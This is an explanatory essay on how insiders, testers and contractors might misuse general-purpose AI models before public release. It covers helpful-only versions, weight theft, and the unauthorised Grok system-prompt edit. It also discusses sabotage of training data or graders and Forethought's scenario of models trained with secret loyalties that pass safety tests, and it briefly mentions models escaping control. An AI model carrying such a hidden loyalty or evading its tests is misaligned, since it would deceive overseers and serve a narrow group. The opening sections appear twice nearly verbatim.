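# Misuse of general-purpose AI models by people who have access to them

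## Why a model can be misused before it is released

A general-purpose AI model is software that can do many kinds of tasks, such as writing, programming and answering scientific questions. Large language models, which run chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, are the best-known kind. Because one model can do so much, people can also use it to cause harm. For example, a criminal can use a model to find and exploit the same security flaw in a program that an engineer would use it to find and repair.

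Employees, hired raters, outside testers and selected customers use a model before its general release, sometimes months before, and some of them use a version with fewer restrictions than any ordinary customer will get. Most discussion of misuse concerns the customers and members of the public who get the model later.

### From training to general release

A model's developer is the organisation that trains it and first controls access to it. Training adjusts a very large set of numbers, called the model weights, until the model does its tasks well. Anyone with a copy of the weights can run the model and alter it. Developers save working copies during training, so a usable model exists before training ends. Anthropic took several of these "snapshots" of its model Claude Mythos Preview, according to the *System Card* (2026) that reports the company's tests of the model. During training, a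 model's users are mostly the researchers and engineers who train it.

The developer's staff then use the model within the organisation, whether or not it ever goes on sale. This internal use includes writing code, generating training data and running experiments. The people who could misuse the model through internal use are insiders, meaning employees and contractors whom the developer has authorised to use its models or systems.

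Researchers disagree about what internal use includes, and laws have their own wording. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) limits it to systems that a developer makes available only to its own organisation. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026) also counts a publicly released model when staff run it with greater capabilities, wider access or weaker safety filters. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) counts any model that does "privileged tasks" inside a developer, such as AI research or the production of training data, even if outsiders can use the same model. The first definition is too narrow for the study of misuse, because an employee who runs a released model with its filters off can do things that no customer can.

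People outside the developer usually get access to a model before its release. Anthropic uses crowd workers from data-work platforms to choose between answers, rate safety and try to provoke bad behaviour. It also gave Mythos Preview to outside testers, including government organisations, who assessed risks from cyberattacks, weapons, manipulation and loss of control over the model. Testers often get little time. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) notes that Apollo Research and the UK's AI Security Institute had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5. A developer may then open the model to a few partners or customers, and finally to everyone.

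The stages overlap, and people at the same stage can hold very different permissions. *AI Safety Frameworks Should Include Procedures for Model Access Decisions* (2024) uses the term "access regime" for all the permissions that a developer has granted to all groups at one time. A government institute might have the weights, while trusted researchers can retrain the model through an online service and the public can only chat with it. Calling such a model "released" describes only the public's access.

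### What counts as misuse

Misuse means deliberately using a model to cause harm, or using access for a purpose other than the one the developer granted it for. A tester who has a model plan a real break-in commits misuse, and so does a contractor who uses a test account for private work, even if nobody gets hurt. Accidents are not misuse, and neither is harm that a model causes on its own initiative.

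The literature does not consistently distinguish "misuse" from "abuse". METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) describes employees who "misuse" a model and outsiders "abusing" its programming interface, with no apparent difference in meaning. *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (Gipiškis, San Joaquin and colleagues, 2024) uses "misuses and abuses" in one heading and defines neither term. Here, "misuse" covers both.

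### METR's argument

In January 2025 METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, published an essay criticising the focus on checking models before public release. METR had helped to establish that focus, which was central to the safety policies of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and to its own work and that of other outside testers.

Testing just before sale makes sense for ordinary products because the main danger is to the people who buy or use them. Carmakers crash-test cars, toymakers check for parts that a child could choke on, and drug companies run clinical trials. A child can't choke on a toy that is still in the factory, so testing it before it is sold is early enough.

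METR argues that a powerful model doesn't fit this pattern, because merely possessing it or using it privately can endanger people who never bought anything. Economists call such effects externalities. METR describes two ways people could cause this harm.

One way a model can be misused before it is released is through theft. Someone who steals the weights can run the model without the developer's restrictions, and testing how the model behaves does little to stop a thief. In a footnote, METR adds a point about reversibility that seems to me the most original part of the essay.

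## Why a model can be misused before it is released

A general-purpose AI model is software that can do many kinds of tasks, such as writing, programming and answering scientific questions. Large language models, which run chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, are the best-known kind. Because one model can do so much, people can also use it to cause harm. For example, a model that helps an engineer find and fix a security flaw in a program can also help a criminal find and exploit the same flaw.

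Employees, hired raters, outside testers and selected customers all use a model before it is released, sometimes months before, and some of them use a version with fewer restrictions than any ordinary customer will get. Most discussion of misuse concerns ordinary customers and the general public, who get the model last.

### From training to general release

A model's developer is the organisation that trains it and first controls access to it. Training adjusts a very large set of numbers, the model weights, until the model does its tasks well. Anyone with a copy of the weights can run and alter the model. A usable model exists before training ends, because developers save working copies along the way. Anthropic, which develops Claude, took several such "snapshots" of its model Claude Mythos Preview, according to its *System Card* (2026), which reports the company's tests of the model. At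 this stage, a model's users are mostly the researchers and engineers training it.

The next stage is internal use, which means use of the model inside the developer's organisation, whether or not the model ever goes on sale. Staff use it to write code, generate training data and run experiments. The relevant people at this stage are insiders, meaning employees and contractors whom the developer has authorised to use its models or systems.

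Researchers disagree about what internal use includes, and laws define it in other ways. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) limits it to systems available only within the developer's own organisation. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026) also counts a publicly released model when staff run it with greater capabilities, wider access or weaker safety filters. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) counts any model that does "privileged tasks" inside a developer, such as AI research or producing training data, even if outsiders can use the same model. The first definition is too narrow for studying misuse, because an employee who runs a released model with its filters off can do things that no customer can.

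People outside the developer usually get access to a model before its release. Anthropic uses crowd workers from data-work platforms to choose between answers, rate safety and try to provoke bad behaviour. It also gave outside testers, including government organisations, access to Mythos Preview to assess the risks of cyberattacks, weapons, manipulation and loss of control over the model. Testers often get little time. Apollo Research and the UK's AI Security Institute had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5, according to *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026). A developer may then give a few partners or customers access before releasing the model to everyone.

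The stages overlap, and people at the same stage can have very different permissions. *AI Safety Frameworks Should Include Procedures for Model Access Decisions* (2024) uses the term "access regime" for all the permissions a developer has granted to all groups. For example, a government institute might have the model's weights while trusted researchers can retrain it through an online service and the public can only chat with it. Calling such a model "released" describes only the public's access.

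### What counts as misuse

Misuse is deliberately using a model to cause harm, or using access for a purpose other than the one the developer granted it for. A tester who uses a model to plan a real break-in is misusing it, and so is a contractor who uses a test account for private work, even if nobody gets hurt. The definition excludes accidents and harm that a model causes without anyone directing it to.

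The literature does not consistently distinguish "misuse" from "abuse". METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) describes employees who "misuse" a model and outsiders "abusing" its programming interface, with no apparent difference in meaning. *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (Gipiškis, San Joaquin and colleagues, 2024) uses "misuses and abuses" in a single heading and does not distinguish them. Here "misuse" covers both.

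### METR's argument

In January 2025, METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, published an essay that criticised the focus on testing models before public release. The safety policies of OpenAI and Google DeepMind shared this focus, as did the work of outside testers, including METR, which had helped to establish it.

Testing just before release makes sense for ordinary products. Carmakers crash-test cars, toymakers check for parts that a child could choke on, and drug companies run clinical trials. In each case the main danger is to the person who buys or uses the product, so a test just before sale comes early enough.

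METR argues that merely possessing a powerful model, or using it privately, can endanger people who are not customers. Economists call such effects externalities.

A model can be misused before it is released if someone steals its weights. The thief can then run the model without the developer's restrictions, and testing how the model behaves does little to prevent theft. METR notes that a developer can end the danger from public access by taking the model offline, and the danger from internal use by telling staff to stop, but that neither step removes the danger of theft. The weights are worth stealing for as long as the developer stores them, even if nobody trains the model any further.

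Misuse by staff is the other way. Employees might use a model to do harm for ideological or practical reasons. If the developer runs its safety tests after staff have begun to use the model, the tests come too late to prevent this. METR's worry here is partly political: society probably does not want a handful of people deciding in secret how to use an extremely powerful system. (The essay also covers models that pursue goals of their own, which is a separate problem.)

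METR compares AI development to work on dangerous pathogens and nuclear technology, where governments require strong security measures long before anyone deploys the results. By the same reasoning, it wants developers to test for dangerous abilities before widespread internal use at the latest, to secure a model's weights before building a more powerful one, and to monitor activity inside the company. It also wants them to tell the public more. For example, if people do not know that an image generator without the usual restrictions can produce photorealistic pictures of any scene, a malicious user can fool them with pictures they might otherwise distrust.

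Although METR criticises the product-safety approach, it accepts that tests before release can prevent many harms, including cybercrime by outside customers and the mass spread of knowledge about weapons of mass destruction. It considers such tests probably necessary. METR also says the approach would be right if most of the risk came from malicious end-users or from mass adoption, but its essay gives no figures to show that this is not the case.

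METR's point about timing is hard to dispute, because a check cannot prevent misuse that was already possible before the check took place. Its point about theft needs a qualification. Delaney and colleagues think that stealing a model in internal use is probably no easier than stealing the weights of a publicly available one, and possibly harder. METR's point still holds, because a developer that keeps a model off the market still has weights to protect. But their view implies that theft is no special reason to worry about the period before release, except that the thief would get a better model than the public has.

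### Access matters more than release

Gipiškis and colleagues reach a similar conclusion in their catalogue of sources of risk from general-purpose AI and measures against them, which is meant for people who write safety standards. The entry on high-impact misuse covers malicious actors who could do great damage with a general-purpose system "if they gain unrestricted or unmonitored access". That condition doesn't depend on whether the model has been released. An unreleased model that staff can run without filters or logging may be more useful to a criminal than a public chatbot with good filters and logging.

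Restrictions limit what a person can get from the model, while monitoring gives someone a chance to notice what that person is doing. An internal system can have one without the other, for instance by logging every request but refusing none.

Other entries in the catalogue cover cases where a developer shares the weights with a select group, such as academic researchers. As more people get a copy, a leak becomes more likely and its source harder to trace. After a leak, the developer can no longer shut the model down. Gipiškis and colleagues contrast sharing the weights with "structured access", where everybody reaches the model through one central point that the developer can monitor and can close to anyone who misuses it. The catalogue does not rank its risks by likelihood, so it can support a claim about what makes misuse possible but not about how common misuse is.

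At least one such leak is well known. In February 2023, Meta offered its LLaMA model to researchers case by case. One week after Meta began taking requests, the weights were on the open internet (Brammer, 2023, *How Does Access Impact Risk?*).

Brammer's report for the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, sets out seven levels of access, from fully closed to fully open, and concludes that the risk of malicious use rises as access widens at each level. This conclusion rests partly on the judgement of a working group, so it is closer to informed opinion than to measurement. The scale describes outsiders' access, but some employees of a "fully closed" developer already have the access that outsiders get only near the fully open end.

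### Forms of access

What someone can do with a model depends heavily on how they can access it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) lists forms of access that range from hosted services, where a user has only an app or website, through programming interfaces and fine-tuning services, to weights that anyone can download. These forms can be ranked by strength. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) notes that a person with the weights can work out everything that weaker forms of access would show, but a person with weaker access cannot work out everything the weights would show. The table adds two forms that seldom reach the public: a version that does not refuse requests, and control over the model itself.

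| Form of access | What it lets a person do | Can the developer withdraw it? |
|---|---|---|
| Product, such as a chat app | Ask questions and set tasks within the app's limits and safeguards | Yes, by closing the account or the service |
| Programming interface | Send requests from one's own software, and so automate and repeat them | Yes, by cancelling the user's credentials |
| Fine-tuning (extra training on examples that the user chooses) | Change the model's behaviour, and sometimes bring out abilities that its earlier training had suppressed | Yes, as long as the altered model stays on the developer's servers |
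| Helpful-only version | Get answers that the ordinary version would refuse to give | Yes, if the developer hosts it |
| Model weights | Run, copy and alter the model without any of the developer's safeguards | No, once a copy is outside the developer's control |
| Control of training or of the system prompt (the standing instructions that come before a user's request) | Change how the model behaves for everyone who uses it | The permission, yes; a hidden change lasts until someone finds and reverses it |

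Even a "yes" in the last column covers only future use. If a customer has already used a model to find a flaw in a bank's software, they will still know about the flaw after their account is closed.

Unlike in the other rows, the person in the bottom row need not ask the model for anything harmful. Delaney and colleagues describe how a rogue insider could poison the next model's training data or corrupt the tests used to evaluate it. Other people would then use the damaged model in good faith.

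### Why developers make helpful-only versions

A helpful-only model is one that a developer has trained to comply with requests, without the usual training to refuse harmful ones. Developers need such models for safety testing.

A refusal hides what a model can do, so a tester can easily mistake a well-guarded model for a harmless one. If a tester asks for help with a dangerous laboratory procedure and the model refuses, the tester learns that the refusal works on that wording, but not whether the model could explain the procedure. Somebody might later find a wording that gets around the refusal, or steal the weights and train the refusal away, and any dangerous capability would then be available to them. Testers therefore want to measure the model without its safeguards, which include trained refusals, filters and logging. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues recommend giving testers helpful-only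 versions, which lack trained refusals, and the option of switching off classifiers, which are separate programs that read requests or answers and block harmful ones.

Anthropic, for example, used a helpful-only snapshot of Mythos Preview in a trial where people wrote virology protocols with the model's help. The trial was meant to measure uplift, which is how much a model raises a person's chance of completing a harmful task. It compared these participants with others who used an older model, Claude Opus 4.6, and others who had no AI help. Anthropic also used helpful-only versions in tests of influence operations and of the model's ability to evade safeguards.

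So testing how dangerous a model could be produces the version that is easiest to misuse, and gives staff and sometimes outside testers access to it. Delaney and colleagues say this practice substantially increases the potential for misuse. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues mention a malicious tester who gets a helpful-only model to assist with a cyberattack. They treat this as an extreme case, however, and think developers can manage such risks with technical, legal and physical precautions. Neither group reports that such misuse has happened.

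A helpful-only model lacks the ordinary version's refusals but has no more knowledge. It adds little for someone who wants help that the ordinary model gives freely, such as writing a persuasive email. It makes a large difference only where the model has dangerous knowledge and the ordinary model's refusals would have withstood attempts to get around them.

### How long insiders have a model to themselves

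GPT-4 was used internally and tested for safety for about six months before OpenAI launched it in March 2023. Delaney and colleagues believe that such periods have since become shorter, and mention three weeks for GPT-5. However, three weeks is how long METR had access to the model before launch, and OpenAI's own staff may have had it for longer.

The dates for Mythos Preview are firmer. Anthropic made an early version available to its staff on 24 February 2026 and announced the model on 7 April, six weeks later. Because early signs in training pointed to very strong capabilities, Anthropic held a 24-hour review before allowing widespread internal use, the first time it had done so. The review was meant to ensure that the model itself would not damage the company's internal infrastructure, which is different from checking what employees might do with it.

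During those six weeks the model could already find and exploit "zero-day" vulnerabilities, flaws that a program's makers do not yet know about, in major operating systems and web browsers without human guidance. METR had described this situation in general terms a year earlier. A group of insiders could use a capability that Anthropic considered too risky to offer generally, while most software makers had no chance to prepare.

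The announcement in April did not bring general release either. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview only to a limited set of partners that maintain important software, on terms that restricted them to cybersecurity work. The public had to wait until June, when Anthropic released a newer model in two configurations. Claude Fable 5, for general use, has extra safeguards in high-risk fields. Claude Mythos 5 has the relevant safeguards lifted and goes only to a small number of trusted partners. According to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026), the main practical difference is that Fable 5 passes certain requests about hacking, biology and chemistry to an older, weaker model. Even after general release, partners still had access to capabilities that the public did not.

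For some models the period of internal use has no planned end. In its risk report of August 2026, Anthropic described an unreleased system, "Model 2", that staff used heavily for coding, data generation and agentic work, in which a model carries out a series of steps by itself. The company had no plans to release it. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports Anthropic's explanation that it routinely trains exploratory versions it does not mean to sell.

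How far ahead Model 2 was depends on the measure. *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), Zvi Mowshowitz's commentary on the document, highlights a test of how well a model can stand in for Anthropic's researchers, on which Model 2 scored 62.8% and Mythos 5 scored 50.3%. On a broader index of capability, the lead was only about a month of progress, though Mowshowitz suspects that this understates it. He lists several possible reasons for holding the model back, including specialisation and danger. Anthropic's statements give no basis for concluding that the company found Model 2 too dangerous to sell.

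Stix and colleagues had expected something like this in 2025. They argued that companies would first use their most advanced systems internally and might never release some of them, because a developer that can automate its own research has good reason not to share the tool with competitors.

By late 2026, safety had also become a reason to keep models internal. In November, Mills (2026) reported in the Axios article *AI employees sound alarm* that Anthropic and OpenAI both held models far more powerful than their public ones, and that many employees no longer believed these could be released safely. Staff were debating whether to keep future models for internal use only. Mills had more than two dozen unnamed sources, whose main fear was that people would lose control of the models. But keeping models internal would also affect the risk of misuse, because it would leave the strongest models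 with exactly the people whom pre-release tests do not cover. OpenAI replied that it had adopted safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." METR had been arguing the same thing since January 2025.

### A few staff against a billion users

An obvious objection is that most misuse must happen after release, when far more people have access, so developers should focus on preventing it then. A developer has perhaps a few thousand employees, whom it has chosen and can dismiss, while a popular product can have a billion users, some of whom are certainly criminals.

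As an invented example, suppose that 2,000 insiders can use a model before release and a billion people can use it afterwards. The public then outnumbers the insiders by 500,000 to one. If the average person in each group were equally dangerous, insiders would account for very little of the total risk. For the two groups to pose equal risk, the average insider's expected harm (the chance of causing harm multiplied by its size) would have to be 500,000 times that of the average member of the public.

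Insiders are extremely unlikely to commit as much everyday fraud or harassment with a model before its release as the public does afterwards. The comparison is less clear for rare and very large harms. An insider may have a stronger model with no refusals, the skill to use it well, and access to the systems that train its successor. A catastrophe also needs only one person, so the millions of users who write a rude email or cheat on an essay don't add to the public's share of this risk. However, employees have gone through a hiring process, work among colleagues and have a lot to lose, and very few people of any kind want to cause a catastrophe.

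An insider's advantage also depends on how long it takes the public to get similar capabilities. If the same model is released six weeks later, the insider has a six-week head start, and how much advantage remains after that depends on the safeguards at release. If the model is never released, the head start lasts until public models catch up. The relevant measure here is marginal risk, the risk that a model adds beyond what public models and other tools already make possible.

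METR's argument shows that misuse can begin before release. Whether this is a large part of total misuse depends on how many people have each form of access, how many of them would try to do harm, and how much the model would improve their chances. The argument does not include these numbers.

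## Misuse by the developer's own staff

A developer's employees can use its newest model without breaking in, because their work already gives them access. In a guide to reporting on internal use, written for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, Delaney and colleagues list three harms a rogue insider could cause: direct misuse of the model's abilities, copying of its weights, and sabotage of the developer's research or later models. They suggest that such an insider might act out of personal grievance or ideology, or for a foreign government.

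Each outcome requires different permissions, so a developer can be well protected against one and exposed to another.

### What each kind of harm requires

Direct misuse takes the least access because a person only needs to be able to send requests to the model. Delaney and colleagues give the development of biological weapons and large-scale cyberattacks as examples. An insider may have a model that is stronger than the public's and does not refuse harmful requests. Staff also give models long technical tasks every day, so a harmful task may stand out less than it would on a new customer's account.

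However, the model supplies only part of what an attack needs. An employee who gets advice on growing a dangerous virus still needs a laboratory and the skill to work in it, but one who has the model search a bank's software for flaws may need little more than a computer. If so, insiders' advantage over the public is probably greatest in hacking.

Copying a model's weights requires more access than chatting with it. A thief must be able to read the files that store the weights, or control a machine that has loaded them, and must then transfer a very large amount of data out without setting off an alarm. An outsider starts with no such access, but an engineer who maintains the training systems may already be able to read the files and may know where the developer keeps older copies. Delaney and colleagues want developers to also report who can access the weights of retired models that are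 still highly capable.

Anyone who obtains a model's weights can use the model to speed up their own AI research. But a lone employee is unlikely to have the expensive hardware needed to run a leading model, so stealing the weights makes most sense with the backing of a company or government. In 2024 the Justice Department charged a Google software engineer with stealing more than 500 confidential files of AI trade secrets while secretly working for companies based in China. An insider with a buyer abroad could also try to steal model weights.

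Developers' security may not stop the most capable thieves. According to Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, cited by Delaney and colleagues, the company's security standard at the time was not meant to stop sophisticated insiders. In *Managing Risks from Internal AI Systems*, Acharya and Delaney judge that the industry's security measures are probably insufficient against advanced attackers such as nation-states.

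Sabotage depends on permission to change things such as training data, training code, safety tests or the AI programs that grade another model's work. Outsiders can still plant misleading text on public websites and hope that a developer collects it for training, but they cannot know whether it will be used. A researcher who prepares the training data can insert the text directly and then look at the result.

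According to Delaney and colleagues, the effects of sabotage could compound and be hard to detect. For example, if somebody corrupts a program that grades models, every model trained on its grades may inherit the fault. A deliberate mistake can also look just like the many honest ones in research code.

### The recording device at OpenAI

The best-known recent accusation against an AI developer's employee mainly concerns a hidden recorder and, to a lesser extent, AI tools. On 9 October 2026, federal agents arrested Abdulrahman Alfozan, a 35-year-old Saudi national who had worked as an engineer at OpenAI since July 2025. Prosecutors charged him with using, or trying to use, a device to intercept spoken conversations.

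The Justice Department's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026) alleges that on about 30 September, OpenAI staff found a recorder with encrypted contents, wrapped in toilet paper, in a USB port behind a television in an executive conference room. OpenAI concluded that it had been there for about two days. Cameras had allegedly filmed Alfozan on several earlier dates near the room, which he had no authority to use.

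Prosecutors also allege that he used an AI tool meant for OpenAI's employees to find internal documents about executives' visits to Saudi Arabia and to learn which OpenAI officials were likely to meet Saudi ministers. AsiaOne's *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years, sources say* (2026), a Reuters report, describes the court filing that contains these allegations. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Engineer Charged Over Alleged Hidden Recording Device* (2026) describes further questions to an unnamed "productivity tool" about meeting rooms, calendars and where OpenAI's leaders met. This may or may not have been the same tool.

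*FBI says an OpenAI engineer used his wife's AI chatbot* (Gioino, 2026) reports the FBI's claim that Alfozan used his wife's chatbot account to work out how to plant the device. The complaint, as Bot Mutiny summarises it, attributes the requests only to an account associated with his wife that shared several identifiers with his own. The requests covered building, hiding and remotely accessing a recorder. Prosecutors would still have to prove who typed them.

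If the allegations are true, only the use of the staff tool was a misuse of insider access, since any customer could have asked a chatbot how to build a recorder. An employee might ask the questions about meetings for innocent reasons, so a model trained to refuse dangerous requests would have had no obvious cause to refuse them.

Alfozan has pleaded not guilty. *Former OpenAI engineer accused of planting a bug faces trial in January* (Constantin, 2026) reports that his trial will begin on 20 January 2027, that he faces up to five years in prison, and that prosecutors have not charged him with espionage. Prosecutors' public statements have gone further than the charge. The US Attorney spoke of people who "seek to steal our technology". In a memo arguing for his detention, prosecutors described frequent messages between Alfozan and a member of the Saudi royal family who wanted him to join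 an AI project in Saudi Arabia, according to *OpenAI employee arrested for listening device communicated with Saudi royal, feds say* (ABC News, 2026). They added that he could face "additional serious charges".

In late November a judge ordered Alfozan's release on a $1 million bond, according to AFP's *US Judge Orders Release of Saudi Engineer in OpenAI Case* (2026). The defence had told the court that prosecutors admitted finding no new evidence that he was stealing trade secrets or working as a Saudi agent. Bot Mutiny's *Judge Allows Release of Alfozan, Accused of Bugging OpenAI Conference Room* (2026) reports that prosecutors objected that the defence was treating an unfinished investigation as complete. OpenAI, which fired him, said after the arrest that it had no indication he had improperly accessed or taken model weights, source code or customer data.

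The charge covers only the recording, so neither a conviction nor an acquittal would settle whether Alfozan misused an AI tool. The allegations also do not amount to any of the three outcomes in the IAPS guide, which excludes harm that insiders do without the developer's models. The case is better evidence that AI developers are targets for spying than that their staff misuse models.

### Who could read OpenAI's code

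Some former employees were not surprised by the arrest. Five people familiar with OpenAI told Reuters that staff had warned its leaders and board about security, in some cases before ChatGPT launched in late 2022. Some staff came to think that management cared more about keeping up with Google and Anthropic than about security.

Their main complaint was how much everybody could see. OpenAI kept most of its code in a single repository, so anyone with access could read the details of many projects, including sensitive ones unrelated to their own work. The company had also kept much of its research documentation on GitHub, a code-sharing site, and Slack, a workplace messaging service.

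The size of the repository may once have put off some intruders, because a person could spend weeks looking for the useful parts. AI agents can now search that much material, according to the AsiaOne article. An employee who always had permission to read a million files, but could never have found the ten important ones, can now ask a model to find them.

OpenAI disputes that its internal security is lax. It says it keeps much of its most sensitive work in separate repositories with strict access controls, and that its shared repository contains neither all of its code nor the model weights. One of the five sources agreed that the company had restricted access to sensitive work. A spokesperson, Elana Widmann, said that OpenAI invests heavily in protection against insiders, criminals and nation-states, and that its recent actions showed the security programme "doing its job". According to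 one source, a senior executive moved a quarter of OpenAI's production engineers to security infrastructure in August 2026.

The two accounts are compatible, because OpenAI could have locked away its weights while letting too many people read its code. Wide reading access would help someone steal research ideas or plan a later theft, but it would not by itself let them copy or change a model. The sources are anonymous and some of what they describe is in the past, so their account is weaker evidence about OpenAI's security at the end of 2026.

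Tighter controls also slow down the people who work under them. Will DePue, a researcher who resigned from OpenAI in April 2026, wrote that competition is so tense that AI leaders "can't sacrifice velocity for security".

### The change to Grok's instructions

In May 2025, someone at xAI, the company Elon Musk founded, misused their access to Grok, the company's chatbot, which answers posts on the social network X. On 14 May, Grok began bringing up claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in replies to posts about baseball and other unrelated subjects.

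xAI explained the next day, in a statement on X, that somebody had made an unauthorised change to Grok's system prompt at about 3:15 in the morning, Pacific time. The change told Grok to give a particular response on a political topic, which xAI said violated its internal policies and core values. Whoever did it had got around the company's usual review of such changes. xAI promised to publish Grok's system prompts, to stop employees from changing them without review, and to set up a team to watch Grok's answers around the clock. It did not name the person or give a motive.

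This person needed only permission to edit a few lines of text, not a secret model, dangerous knowledge or a copy of the weights, to change what Grok told a huge number of people who had not asked for it. The case resembles sabotage, but it does not fit neatly into the IAPS list because the target was a product already in public use rather than the research behind a future model.

Users noticed the change within hours because it was clumsy. An instruction that slanted Grok's answers only when somebody asked about South Africa would have been much harder to spot. In February 2025, users had found a similar change, an instruction in Grok's system prompt to ignore sources that accused Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. Igor Babuschkin, a co-founder of xAI, blamed an employee who had made the change without asking anyone.

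### When the leaders are the insiders

xAI could call these changes violations because, by its account, nobody in charge had approved them. If a chief executive orders the same edit, it is authorised. This makes misuse by leaders awkward to define, since the people who decide what access is for can hardly exceed their own permission. What remains is the other half of the definition, deliberate harm, and leaders may sincerely deny that they intend any.

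*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), written for the research organisation Forethought by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, is the most detailed account of how bad this could get. Anyone trying to seize a country by force has so far needed soldiers to obey and officials to keep the government running, and the attempt fails if enough of them refuse. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar argue that AI able to do these people's work would remove this check, so that a very small group, or even one person, could take power in an established democracy.

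Some misuse scenarios begin with a head of state who replaces soldiers and officials with obedient AI systems. Others begin inside an AI developer, where a few senior people have exclusive access to a model far better than anything outside the company at hacking, persuasion, strategy and weapons design. They could run many copies of it on a single plan. Other people would have little chance to prepare, because they might not know the model existed.

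Stix and colleagues have a related worry that a company whose AI automates its own research could keep pulling ahead and accumulate power that nobody outside detects or restrains, which could disrupt democratic institutions gradually or abruptly. They discuss this separately from misuse, which they mostly leave out of their report. Separating the two seems right, because a company could become this powerful without anybody breaking a rule.

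Forethought also describes secret loyalties. Someone who controls training could build a model that passes its safety tests and behaves normally for everyone, but would serve that person when it mattered. Governments and armies might then buy it. If models help train their successors, the loyalty could pass from one generation to the next, long after that person had stopped doing anything suspicious.

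Exclusive access may not be much of an advantage. Several developers compete closely, and a model that stays internal, like Anthropic's Model 2, may be only slightly ahead of released ones. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar expect leads to grow once AI does most AI research, but this is uncertain and depends partly on whether competitors automate their research at about the same time.

Another objection is that plotters inside a company would need engineers to run the model and hide the evidence, and any of those engineers could go to the police or the press. The insiders who voiced their fears to Axios in November 2026 did so when no coup seemed imminent. The risk of exposure is a good reason to think a plot would be difficult today. That reason weakens as models take over the engineers' work, which is the situation the Forethought argument is about.

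A company also has no army. A government could cut off its electricity, seize its data centres and arrest its executives. These are strong reasons to doubt that a company could carry out a coup on its own. They are weaker if the head of government takes part, or if the country's armed forces already depend on the company's models.

A model with a secret loyalty would have to recognise the right moment to act without giving itself away beforehand, and its maker could not test this openly. Users caught both changes to Grok's prompt, but those changes were much cruder than a loyalty trained into the weights and involved plain text and obvious behaviour. The users' success is therefore weak evidence about whether testers would catch a careful attempt.

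The argument is weak as a forecast because it depends on abilities and leads that may never arrive together. It is more convincing about what would be lost if they did, since a leader who gives a terrible order must currently find people willing to carry it out.

Reducing the risk of misuse by a small group with exclusive access can increase the risk of misuse by others, and vice versa. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar want developers to share their strongest systems with several independent parties so that no small group has them alone, but this also gives more people the chance to misuse them. Anthropic limited Mythos Preview to selected partners, which kept a powerful hacking tool away from criminals but left it with a small group.

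### What the public record can show

Delaney and colleagues cite no case in which an insider used an unreleased model to carry out an attack. This is more reassuring about large harms than small ones. People would notice an engineered epidemic or the collapse of a payment system, even if they never learned that an AI company's employee had caused it, so the absence of such disasters is some evidence that insiders have not misused models on that scale.

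It is much weaker evidence about smaller harms, copied weights or sabotage. The incidents at OpenAI and xAI came to light because they left traces that other people found, a gadget behind a television at OpenAI and thousands of strange replies at xAI. An employee who used an internal model to break into another company might leave the clearest evidence in the developer's own logs, if it kept any. The developer might never check them, and if it did, it might prefer to dismiss the employee quietly, particularly with a stock market listing ahead, as both OpenAI and Anthropic had in late 2026.

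Delaney and colleagues want developers to give regulators their information about insider threats in a confidential annex, because details of vetting and monitoring could help a malicious employee evade these checks. This is sensible, but it means the public would still see little even if every developer reported fully. Stix and colleagues found no public evidence on whether companies use their internal systems with incomplete safeguards.

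Employees could fill some of the gap, but speaking up can be risky and the line between misuse and legitimate work is not always clear. *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Chan, 2026) reports that OpenAI dismissed Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni in October 2026 for violating its policies on handling sensitive information. The researchers accused the company of putting corporate interests before safety, which OpenAI denied. Korbak said he was told he was dismissed for how he had communicated with METR, which OpenAI had brought in to investigate a security incident. He said talking to METR was his job. The researchers wrote in a letter that Balesni had taken care to remove sensitive details from material before sharing it. OpenAI gave no further details, so outsiders cannot tell whether the three misused their access or lost their jobs for using it as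 intended.

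## Misuse by contractors, outside testers and partners

Other companies choose many of the outsiders who use a developer's models. Between May 2025 and April 2026, about 50,000 people had access to Anthropic's models through the platforms where it collects human feedback, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026). Outside vendors, not Anthropic, had vetted them.

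### Why developers need outsiders

Most of these people are paid raters, who typically talk to a model, see two possible answers and pick the better one. The developer then trains the model to give more answers like the ones raters picked. This takes far more judgements than a research team could make by itself, so developers buy them from data-labelling vendors, which recruit and pay the raters. Some raters also do red-teaming, which means trying to get harmful answers out of a model so that the developer can fix the weakness. Red-teaming can properly include asking how to grow a dangerous bacterium, so a red-teamer who wanted to poison people could ask the same question as part of the job.

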